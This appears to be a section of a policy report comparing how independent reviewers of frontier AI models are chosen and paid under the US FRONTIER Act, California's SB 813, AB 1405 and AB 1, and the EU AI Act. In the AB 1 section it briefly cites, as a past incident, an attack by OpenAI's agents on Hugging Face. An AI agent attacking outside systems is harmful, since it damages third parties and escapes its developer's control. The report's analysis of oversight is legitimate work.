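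This protection is nearly complete. A business that lost $2 billion in an AI-run cyberattack could not recover anything from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception excludes property damage. The immunity should make insurance cheaper and lead more organisations to apply. It also removes one reason to be careful, since an IVO that does sloppy work risks its licence but not its capital. The victims could still sue the developer, but they would bear the loss themselves if the developer could not pay.

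The bill gives IVOs immunity only from claims over a catastrophe. That immunity does not cover the lawsuit Brundage and colleagues describe, in which a developer sues over a critical finding that lowers its share price. Compliance auditors under Section 4(c) get no immunity, and the bill leaves it unclear whether an IVO's subcontractors would. Reviewers would therefore still need insurance, and probably lawyers to check their reports.

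The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the IVO market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, look for barriers that keep new ones out, and recommend changes. The bill does not require the reports to cover fees, although the GAO could treat prices as part of the state of the market. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, but the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days of that year to write the licensing rules, so the market might still be small.

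### Regulatory markets and private governance

The IVO model comes from proposals to let private bodies do much of a regulator's work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls her version "regulatory markets". Under her plan, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, which compete for business from developers. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them. Developers therefore pay directly for oversight, while taxpayers pay for supervising the private regulators.

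Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a voluntary version called "private governance". A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models. The developer would pay for oversight, as under Hadfield's plan, but the people harmed would bear some of the cost of accidents because they could no longer recover their losses from the developer. The FRONTIER Act is harder on developers because it makes review compulsory and protects only the IVO.

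Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Fathom, a nonprofit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it licenses competing verifiers and lets the government remove those whose work fails. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. At the state level, California's governor signed a law on independent verification in September, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

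Competition among verifiers may not improve reviews when the developer is the customer, because a verifier can win business by charging less or asking fewer questions as well as by offering better tests. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes this objection in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. It considers the developer's power to select and pay the verifier a key design flaw in the IVO model, and criticizes the FRONTIER Act on the same grounds. Charlie Bullock, a LawAI researcher, nonetheless told Trahan's office that the bill was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting that some flaws remained.

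### Mandatory insurance

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's risks and pay the claims if something goes wrong, so its own money would be at stake. By contrast, an IVO that is too lenient loses nothing after a catastrophe unless the government revokes its licence.

Suppose an insurer covers losses of up to $10 billion and estimates the annual chance of such a loss at 1 in 1,000. It needs at least $10 million a year to cover the expected claims. If the true chance is 1 in 250, it needs at least $40 million. The insurer would spend $2 million on a review that revealed the difference. It would recover that cost through the premium, so the developer would still pay, but the reviewer would work for the insurer, which wants an accurate estimate of the risk.

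The incentive is weaker for very rare events, because an insurer that charges too little could collect premiums for decades before a claim arrives, and its managers may have left by then. Developers could still shop around for an insurer that asks few questions. If a catastrophe cost more than the policy's limit and the developer could not pay the rest, the victims or taxpayers would have to.

Insurers also lack the information they would need. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, examines cover for companies that use AI. It finds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers'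 security. Insurers of frontier developers might therefore still need specialist reviewers, much like IVOs, to set a price, though insurers, not developers, would hire them.

### Verifiers assigned by the government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would begin with public examiners because it believes that no healthy market for IVOs exists. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out three phases:

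1. The government examines every covered developer itself.
2. The government and one IVO, which the developer selects, both examine the developer in each area of risk.
3. Two IVOs examine the developer in each area. The developer selects one and the government assigns the other.

The plan moves to a later phase only if officials certify that enough qualified IVOs exist. Even in the third phase, the government would do some of the examinations itself to keep its skills and check the IVOs' work. It would also always decide whether a developer's framework was good enough, a judgment the FRONTIER Act initially gives to the IVO.

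A second verifier makes leniency easier to detect. If the verifier chosen by the developer found no problems and the one chosen by the government found several, officials would have reason to question the first review. An IVO that expected this comparison would have less to gain from pleasing its client. But the protection is expensive. ARI lists five areas of risk, including cyberattacks and biological or other weapons, so with two verifiers for each, the third phase would involve up to ten separate examinations of each developer. One IVO could cover several areas, which would save some money.

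The first phase needs dedicated government funding. Taxpayers would pay if the money came from the general budget, and developers would pay if Congress charged them a levy. In the later phases, a developer would normally pay the IVO it had selected. An assigned IVO could also bill the developer, or it could be paid from a central pool, which would better protect its independence.

ARI expects the volume of work to be the government's main difficulty, since more developers and more uses of AI will need examining. Hiring could be just as hard, because the government would compete with developers and private reviewers for the same small group of specialists.

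### OpenAI's endorsement

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for compulsory national safety rules with independent assessment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argued that the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups. He did not name the FRONTIER Act or discuss who should pay reviewers. Six days later, at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, he said that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including its requirement for independent audits. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

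The cost of a review is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the payment rule is good. OpenAI's own plan for federal law would have let each developer hire its auditor without government licensing. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom compared that plan with Anthropic's proposal and an earlier draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, and judged it the weakest of the three at separating the company that builds a model from the one that tests it.

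## California: from voluntary verification to evaluators assigned by the state

California does not require any frontier developer to buy an outside review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that regulate the reviewers. SB 813 sets up state certification for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. A newer bill, AB 1, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies, whereas Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers choose their evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026.

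### Audit duties that lawmakers dropped

California first tried to require audits of frontier developers in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts to develop a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

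SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in 2025. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

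An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required each large developer, from 2030, to hire a private auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety protocol. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) notes that the auditor would have had access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and that the attorney general would have received the results. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill, but Illinois later enacted a very similar one.

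According to the same committee analysis, lawmakers also cut audit clauses from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health-care software. By July 2026, California had not enacted any audit requirement for AI. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep them independent. It based this partly on a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

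Two facts cast doubt on this explanation. The trade groups wrote their letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill that would supply some of the missing rules, so the lack of rules cannot have been their only objection. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, also chairs the committee whose conclusion supports it. Still, the explanation accounts for why California is building a supply of approved reviewers before it requires anyone to hire them.

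### SB 813: certified reviewers, but no duty to hire one

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of the "private governance" idea. It would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over harm from a certified model would have started with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much the bill then changed.

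A Senate committee held back the bill in May 2025. McNerney rewrote it in January 2026 without the presumption. That version would create a state commission to designate IVOs and let it charge IVOs and other applicants fees to cover its reasonable costs. He removed the fees in June.

The bill nearly stalled again in August. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that an Assembly committee placed it on the suspense file, where bills that cost the state money are held for a decision and many fail. The committee released it eight days later. McNerney then gave the commission's work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, and this change probably made the bill cheaper. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30.

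The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. The deadline applies only to these rules, so the first IVO could be certified later, although TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes it as the deadline for certifying IVOs.

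The law has no fee clause, so taxpayers will presumably cover the agency's work. Developers will help shape the rules, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

#### "Reasonable market rates"

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the results. Illinois also bans contingent fees, but the market-rate test is new. It could prevent a developer from rewarding a friendly reviewer by paying far more than the work is worth, which the ban alone would miss if the contract didn't mention the findings.

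The test will be hard to apply because reviewers have published few prices. If a developer pays $3 million for a review that another IVO would have done for $1 million, the extra money might have bought goodwill or many more test runs. The agency could tell which only if it knew the hours, computing and scope that each price covered. An unusually low fee is similarly ambiguous, since the reviewer may be planning to do very little or may have a donor who covers the rest.

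The text doesn't define a market rate or give either side a way to ask the agency for a ruling. The test is one of the criteria the agency must consider when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, so an IVO that failed it would risk losing its certification. The law provides no fine or refund.

Free API credits raise the same problem in California as in Illinois. TNW points out that the new law does not settle who pays for computing. An IVO must have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, yet anyone who tests a closed model depends on the developer for access to it. The agency could resolve this by treating access as a normal part of the job and free credits as a payment, valued at list price. An IVO that received $400,000 worth of credits would then have to count them toward its fee. Each IVO must already report changes in its sources of funding that bear on its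 independence, so the agency could check those reports for credits.

#### Why a developer might pay anyway

SB 813 states that it does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". A developer that wants a review chooses its own IVO. Their contract determines what the fee covers, and only the two parties can dispute the amount.

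The law does give developers one reason to buy a review. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit done to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Suppose a developer expects a 2% chance each year of a $1 billion lawsuit, and a favorable audit would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The audit would then be worth about $2 million a year. If the presumption in the 2025 draft had raised the chance of winning to 80%, certification would have been worth $6 million a year. By removing the presumption, McNerney protected people harmed by AI but also reduced what developers would pay for a review.

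A critical audit could help a developer's opponents in court, so developers that expect criticism have a reason not to pay for an audit. Voluntary reviews are therefore likely to cover the most careful companies and miss the ones that most need checking.

Some developers will pay for an audit anyway, because Illinois requires one from 2028. SB 813 directs the agency to accept reports prepared under substantially similar rules where practicable, so one review might serve both states at little extra cost.

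Connecticut's SB 5 creates a smaller voluntary scheme, a pilot with up to five IVOs in which companies that opt in bear the cost. It has the same weakness as California's scheme, since a company can avoid both the cost and the scrutiny by staying out. The limit of five should help each IVO spread its fixed costs over more clients, but it gives developers fewer sellers to choose from.

### AB 1405: auditors pay to register

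AB 1405 charges reviewers a fee to register with the state. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and set the annual fee. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The fees go into a state fund that the legislature can spend only on running the scheme, so none of the money pays for reviews.

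The fee could be large if few auditors register. In 2025, the agency told the Senate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That version capped fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the whole amount, the charge for each auditor would depend mainly on how many registered:

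| Registered auditors | Annual fee if the registry costs $5 million | Annual fee if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 200 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

A large accounting firm could afford any of these fees, while a small nonprofit evaluator might leave the market if the fee were $100,000. Auditors that stayed would try to recover the fee from their clients, so developers would pay part of it. The state can avoid this by using general tax revenue, which the 2025 estimate also listed as a source of funds. It will probably have to do so at first, because few auditors will pay to register while no California law requires frontier developers to hire them.

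The law also exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions from some of the reporting and independence rules, because a state board already regulates their profession. The exemption avoids duplicate paperwork, but it gives accounting firms a cost advantage over specialist evaluators, who may know more about testing models.

Lawmakers weakened one of the independence rules. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer the following month still has a reason to please the client.

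### What supporters and opponents wanted

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the two laws, although they would prefer federal standards, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Their support fits the laws' limited demands, since developers still choose their reviewer and do not have to buy anything.

Anthropic has also called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Neither law provides such funding. The proposal appears in a policy framework the company published in June 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The framework also proposes money for new organizations that want to become evaluators. Under SB 813, a new IVO must find its own start-up money and then earn its income from the companies it assesses.

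Opponents argued mainly that the laws came too early. The trade group BSA told MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating a separate regime. In 2025, the California Board of Accountancy had warned that the earlier version of AB 1405 would produce inconsistent audits with significant differences in cost. That concern is still fair, since the final laws leave prices to the market. But waiting also has drawbacks, because reviewers have little reason to invest in staff and test environments until they know who will hire them, and standards are hard to write without experience of actual reviews.

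Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and more states to follow California. Within three months, Bauer-Kahan had proposed going well beyond audits.

### AB 1: evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), bases the case for it on the past year's incidents. It is unclear whether any of them, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Much of what the public knows about them comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

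The bill would widen the definition of a reportable incident and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

The largest developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with continuing access to its staff, systems and models. These evaluators could see decisions being made and ask questions before a model goes into use, whereas a yearly auditor has to reconstruct decisions from records. The state would assign the evaluators, so they would not need to win repeat business from the developer.

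However, embedded evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for months may come to see problems as the engineers do, or hope to work for the company. Rules on later employment therefore matter more than they do for a short audit. Regular rotation would also help, although each new evaluator would need paid time to learn the company's systems.

#### Which companies would get one

The duty would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's spending test for a "large" developer is more than three times as high, averaging about $333 million a year. A well-funded start-up with no product to sell, which the Illinois revenue test exempts, could still receive an embedded evaluator in California.

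The bill would also count smaller models as frontier models. In *RTFB* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the new threshold at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act.

#### Its chances

AB 1 has unusually strong backing for a new bill. Mowshowitz reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author and that Attorney General Rob Bonta's department is a co-sponsor. He also reports that the bill carries out recommendations from a report the Newsom administration published in November, and in some places goes further. Several OpenAI employees have welcomed it, speaking for themselves and not the company. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems.

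Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bill. Before then, legislative committees will have to estimate what it would cost the state. Their estimate could be the first official cost figure for embedded evaluation of frontier developers.

### Ways to pay an embedded evaluator

Bauer-Kahan's summary does not cover who would pay the evaluators, who would supply their compute or how a developer could dispute the cost. These questions matter more for an embedded evaluator than for an annual auditor because the cost continues all year. The budget below uses invented figures for one team at one developer and assumes that five developers share an evaluation environment.

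| Item | Annual cost | Who might supply it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Three evaluators, including overheads | $1.5 million | The state, from taxes or a levy |
| Computing, at list price | $1 million | The developer, without charge |
| One fifth of a $2 million evaluation environment | $400,000 | The state, which could build it once for everyone |
| Security and insurance | $300,000 | The state, which could buy one policy for all the teams |
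| Total | $3.2 million | |

#### Salaries

The simplest arrangement would have the state assign a team and bill the developer. A $3.2 million bill would equal 3.2% of annual research spending for a company that spends $100 million, but 0.032% for one that spends $10 billion. The evaluators would also know which company their pay came from, although the company could not replace them.

A levy would hide that link but could charge small developers less. Five teams would cost $16 million. If the five companies spent a total of $50 billion on research and split the cost in proportion to that spending, the smallest, spending $100 million, would pay $32,000 instead of $3.2 million, and the larger companies would in effect pay the rest of the cost of its evaluators.

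California's constitution limits how far a levy can go in this direction. Under Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, most state charges count as taxes and need a two-thirds vote in each house. Charges for the reasonable cost of inspections and audits are exempt, but the state has to prove that the total is no higher than necessary and that each payer's share fairly reflects the burden it creates or the benefit it receives. A company that paid for most of another company's evaluators could challenge its share on that ground. Legislators could reduce the risk of a challenge by basing each developer's charge partly on the size of its own evaluator team and partly on its spending.

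Paying from general taxes would avoid the argument over shares, but the evaluators would have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year. State pay scales might also be too low to attract people whom developers want to hire.

#### Computing and office access

The developer can best provide the computing, because its models already run on its own machines. Giving evaluators free use would cost the developer less than the list price, unless its chips are fully occupied and evaluators displace paying customers or research. But the developer controls the supply and could set the token limit too low for a fair test. The state could therefore set a minimum allowance in advance, based on the tests it expects, and let evaluators request more after an incident.

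Desks, badges and secure laptops cost little. The larger expense is the time of the staff who answer evaluators' questions, which only the developer can supply. If the law did not require prompt answers, a company could meet its duty to admit evaluators and still leave them unable to do their work.

#### Evaluation environments

A state that assigns all the evaluators can also give them shared tools. In the budget above, five developers share an environment that would cost each of them $2 million if their evaluators worked separately. A developer that paid for its own environment might also expect to see the tests inside it.

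A Senate analysis of *SB 53* describes the law's plan for CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research. CalCompute could host shared tools such as simulated networks and test tasks. It would be a poor place for an unreleased model, which the developer would want to keep on its own secure systems, so those systems would need a protected connection to CalCompute.

#### Reasonable costs and disputes

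A developer that cannot choose its evaluator has a stronger claim to some control over the price than one that signs its own contract. The state could publish standard daily rates and a yearly budget for each team, and require officials to approve any spending above that budget. The developer would then know the likely cost in advance and could object to particular charges.

The timing of payment matters as much as the amount, because a developer could interrupt a review by withholding money. A rule that the developer must pay first and seek a refund later would prevent this. An administrative judge or an arbitrator could decide refund claims, so that the evaluators would not have to defend their bills to the company they were examining.

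Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced on the same day, could affect how strongly developers object to the expense. Mowshowitz reports that it would set minimum amounts that frontier developers must spend on safety and security. If payments for embedded evaluators counted toward that minimum, a developer just meeting it could pay for its evaluators without increasing its total budget, though it might cut its own safety research to do so unless the law counted the two separately.

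## The EU AI Act: external evaluators, Commission evaluations and certification fees

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has three payment rules for outside review. Under a voluntary code, developers of the most capable general-purpose models give outside evaluators access and computing power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate those models and pay its experts from public funds. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as some biometric tools and AI in medical devices, may have to pay a notified body, a private certifier that checks products before sale.

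| Question | Evaluators under the code | Commission evaluations | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer | The Commission | The company, from a list of notified bodies |
| Who pays? | The developer supplies resources; the code does not mention a fee | The EU budget pays contractors; the developer provides access | The company |
| What does the payment cover? | Access, information, computing and engineering support | Experts' work and the Commission's own test tools | The assessment, at a lower fee for small firms |
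| Who can dispute the amount? | The parties, under their agreement | No cost procedure; the developer can object to an expert | The parties, under their contract |

### What the code requires developers to supply

The Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it does not require them to use external evaluators. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains that commitment. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance another way.

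The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would be covered. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, many more companies will be looking for evaluators.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk. The code names four such risks: biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The signatory must give the evaluators:

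- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as past test results and relevant training data;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most tests;
- "adequate compute budgets", including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- adequate staffing, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

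These terms are far more specific than those in the American laws and bills, none of which mentions a computing budget. The code also gives some guidance on what "adequate" means by requiring tests to match the skill and resources that a relevant attacker could bring to the model. If a criminal group could plausibly use 50 million tokens on one attack, a developer would struggle to justify limiting its tests to 2.5 million. AISI's experiments showed how much that difference can matter.

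Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They report that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The code gives 20 days as an example, not a minimum, so a developer could argue that a particular test needs only ten.

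#### Free access after release

The code uses the word "free" only for the period after release. A signatory must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to its most capable released version, to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the models' written reasoning, where these exist. "Free" most likely means without charge. The signatory must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

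An evaluator with free access to a model may still have to pay a lot for computing. A developer can meet the access requirement by publishing the model's parameters, but the evaluator then has to rent processors to run the model, which can be expensive if the model is large. If the developer provides access through an API instead, the developer bears that cost. A duty to provide a computing budget would also relieve the evaluator of it, but the rules include that duty only for testing before release, not for monitoring afterwards.

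#### The evaluators' own labour

The code does not mention a fee for evaluators. A signatory must ensure "adequate staffing", but it may rely on outside evaluators' assurance that they have enough people. A developer could therefore pay the evaluators' full costs, or supply the model and computing while a donor pays the salaries. The code also requires evaluators to have information-security protocols, which are expensive, but does not require anyone to reimburse evaluators for them.

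The code also lacks Illinois's ban on contingent fees and relies more on disclosure. A signatory's report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, must describe the access and resources its evaluators received, unless the evaluators send that information directly. The AI Office can therefore learn whether a developer allowed evaluators only five days or a tiny token budget, even though it did not approve the terms in advance.

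#### Two exceptions

A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the code appeared, or have passed the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm. This exception saves money when a signatory releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. However, the signatory makes the comparison itself, and lightweight benchmarks can miss abilities that only long, expensive tests reveal.

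The other exception applies when a signatory cannot find a qualified outside evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds no one suitable, it can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception makes the missing fee more important. Suppose a proper evaluation would cost an evaluator €300,000 in salaries and the developer offers only free access. Qualified evaluators may decline, and the developer could then claim that none were available. The AI Office might reject that claim, but the code does not require signatories to offer a reasonable price. Allowing the exception only after a developer has offered to cover the evaluator's costs would fix this.

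#### Relief for smaller companies

The code does not exempt small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or small mid-caps from external evaluation, and the AI Office has no duty to pay for it. Signatories of either size may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" to help them use external evaluators. They may also write shorter model reports. SMEs have fewer than 250 employees and small mid-caps have fewer than 750, and both definitions also include financial limits.

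A laboratory with 100 employees and a very large model could therefore face the same cost as a company with thousands. The relief would be worth more if the AI Office lent small companies the test tools it is already buying for itself.

### Evaluations by the Commission

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents the developer has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

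#### Access at the developer's expense

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, the systems that host it and anything else the developer's employees can access. It can also set a minimum speed and volume for the connection, which addresses a common complaint from testers, who told Axios that they soon hit usage limits. The developer may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

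The 2026 regulation contains no clause on costs. Since the developer must provide the access and has no stated right to reimbursement, it will presumably pay for the tokens, the engineers' time and any processors it sets aside. A developer that charged the list price, or stopped the test when a credit balance ran out, would probably be imposing a constraint that the regulation forbids. TNW observes that the EU's rules on expert reviewers do not settle who pays for compute, but the regulation comes close to settling it for the model under examination. The Commission would still need its own computing for tasks such as running a different model to read the results.

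The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. This saves public money, because the Commission would have to write new questions if the developer recorded the old ones.

A developer has no procedure for disputing the cost of access. It can explain why it needs more time, and it can object to an expert who lacks independence or expertise. It could presumably ask the EU courts to annul a disproportionate request. The regulation allows the Commission to request only access that is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but the Commission first decides what is appropriate.

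#### Who pays the experts

The Commission can find experts by publishing a call and keeping a standing list, appointing members of its scientific panel directly, or buying the work through public procurement. The regulation does not specify their pay. The Commission's existing contracts and the lack of a levy on model developers in the Act suggest that the money will come from the EU budget.

The scientific panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. TNW reports that the Commission set it up on June 1, 2026 with 60 members. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve for two years and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission pays a member who acts as rapporteur (lead author) or as one of up to two contributors on a task the AI Office has requested. It also reimburses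 travel, within its annual budget.

Panel members can prepare a "qualified alert" on their own initiative, and an alert can lead to an Article 92 evaluation. The pay rule covers only work that the AI Office requests, so experts are not paid for raising a danger that the Commission has overlooked. Some will do so anyway, since they joined a public body to prevent harm. But an alert needs the support of more than half the panel, and a persuasive one could take weeks to write.

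EU countries can also call on the panel and may have to pay for its help. The July 2026 amendments set the fees they pay at the same level as the Commission's own payments, so a national authority cannot offer an expert more than the AI Office does.

The independence test could rule out some of the most experienced reviewers. The Commission must consider any contract that an expert had with the developer, or with any other AI provider, during at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared "resources", a word broad enough to include donated API credits. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission applied the test strictly, evaluators would have to choose between working for developers under the code and working for the Commission. Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, the Commission may have to accept some recent ties.

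#### The AI Office's contracts

In 2025, the AI Office invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with model evaluations. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the budget for each of the six contracts. These sums are the budgets on offer, not the winning bids.

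| Subject | Budget |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors in the five risk areas to build new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapt public tests, brief officials on new models and carry out complex evaluations on demand. The agent-testing contract includes cloud infrastructure. Taxpayers are therefore paying for the evaluation environments, a fixed cost that the American laws and bills don't provide for. The Commission can spread that cost by reusing the tests on every developer's models.

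FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the weapons contract. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists two partners and three subcontractors, including EquiStamp, and gives a three-year term. The full budget would give the group €600,000 a year, enough to pay for three full-time specialists across the six organisations at €200,000 per person, including overheads.

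The whole programme is also small. If every contract runs for three years, the total is about €3 million a year. That is €200,000 to €600,000 for each of 5 to 15 developers, before subtracting the cost of building the tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the shortest audit of a single system costs about $300,000. The contracts could support a few serious investigations a year, but not regular deep reviews of every covered developer.

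AI Office employees will do some of the work. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to pay technical staff more than it normally would, as Britain's AISI does. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources, but the ordinary EU budget process determines the amount. A levy on developers would make the office's income more predictable and move the cost from taxpayers to those companies.

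### Certification of high-risk AI systems

The rules on notified bodies apply to products, not general-purpose models, so a frontier developer does not need a certificate to release a chatbot. But notified bodies are the most established European example of licensed private reviewers paid by the companies they review, which is the arrangement the FRONTIER Act would create for very large developers.

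Under the Act, most companies with high-risk AI systems can assess their own compliance, including for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. A company that has not fully applied official technical standards to a biometric system generally needs a notified body to assess it. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

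A company pays the notified body's fee and can normally choose any notified body qualified for its type of system. Article 62 requires notified bodies to take the needs of SMEs into account and reduce fees for them in proportion to their size, market size and other relevant factors. It does not set a percentage for the discount or create a fund to cover it.

Other customers would therefore have to pay for the discount. Suppose a notified body performs 100 assessments a year at €20,000 each, and 20 of its clients are small firms entitled to 40% off that price. To keep its income at €2 million, it must charge the other 80 clients €22,000 each. If those clients can move to a rival with fewer small customers, the body has a reason to avoid small firms. The Act does not oblige it to accept them, and when demand exceeds its capacity, it can take only clients who pay the full price.

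The Commission, rather than a notified body, will assess some systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This applies to systems that the AI Office supervises, including certain systems made by the company that developed the underlying model, where the law requires an outside assessment. The Commission's 2025 proposal for these amendments would have required the company to pay a fee. It would also have let the Commission pass the work to a notified body, which the company would have paid directly but not chosen.

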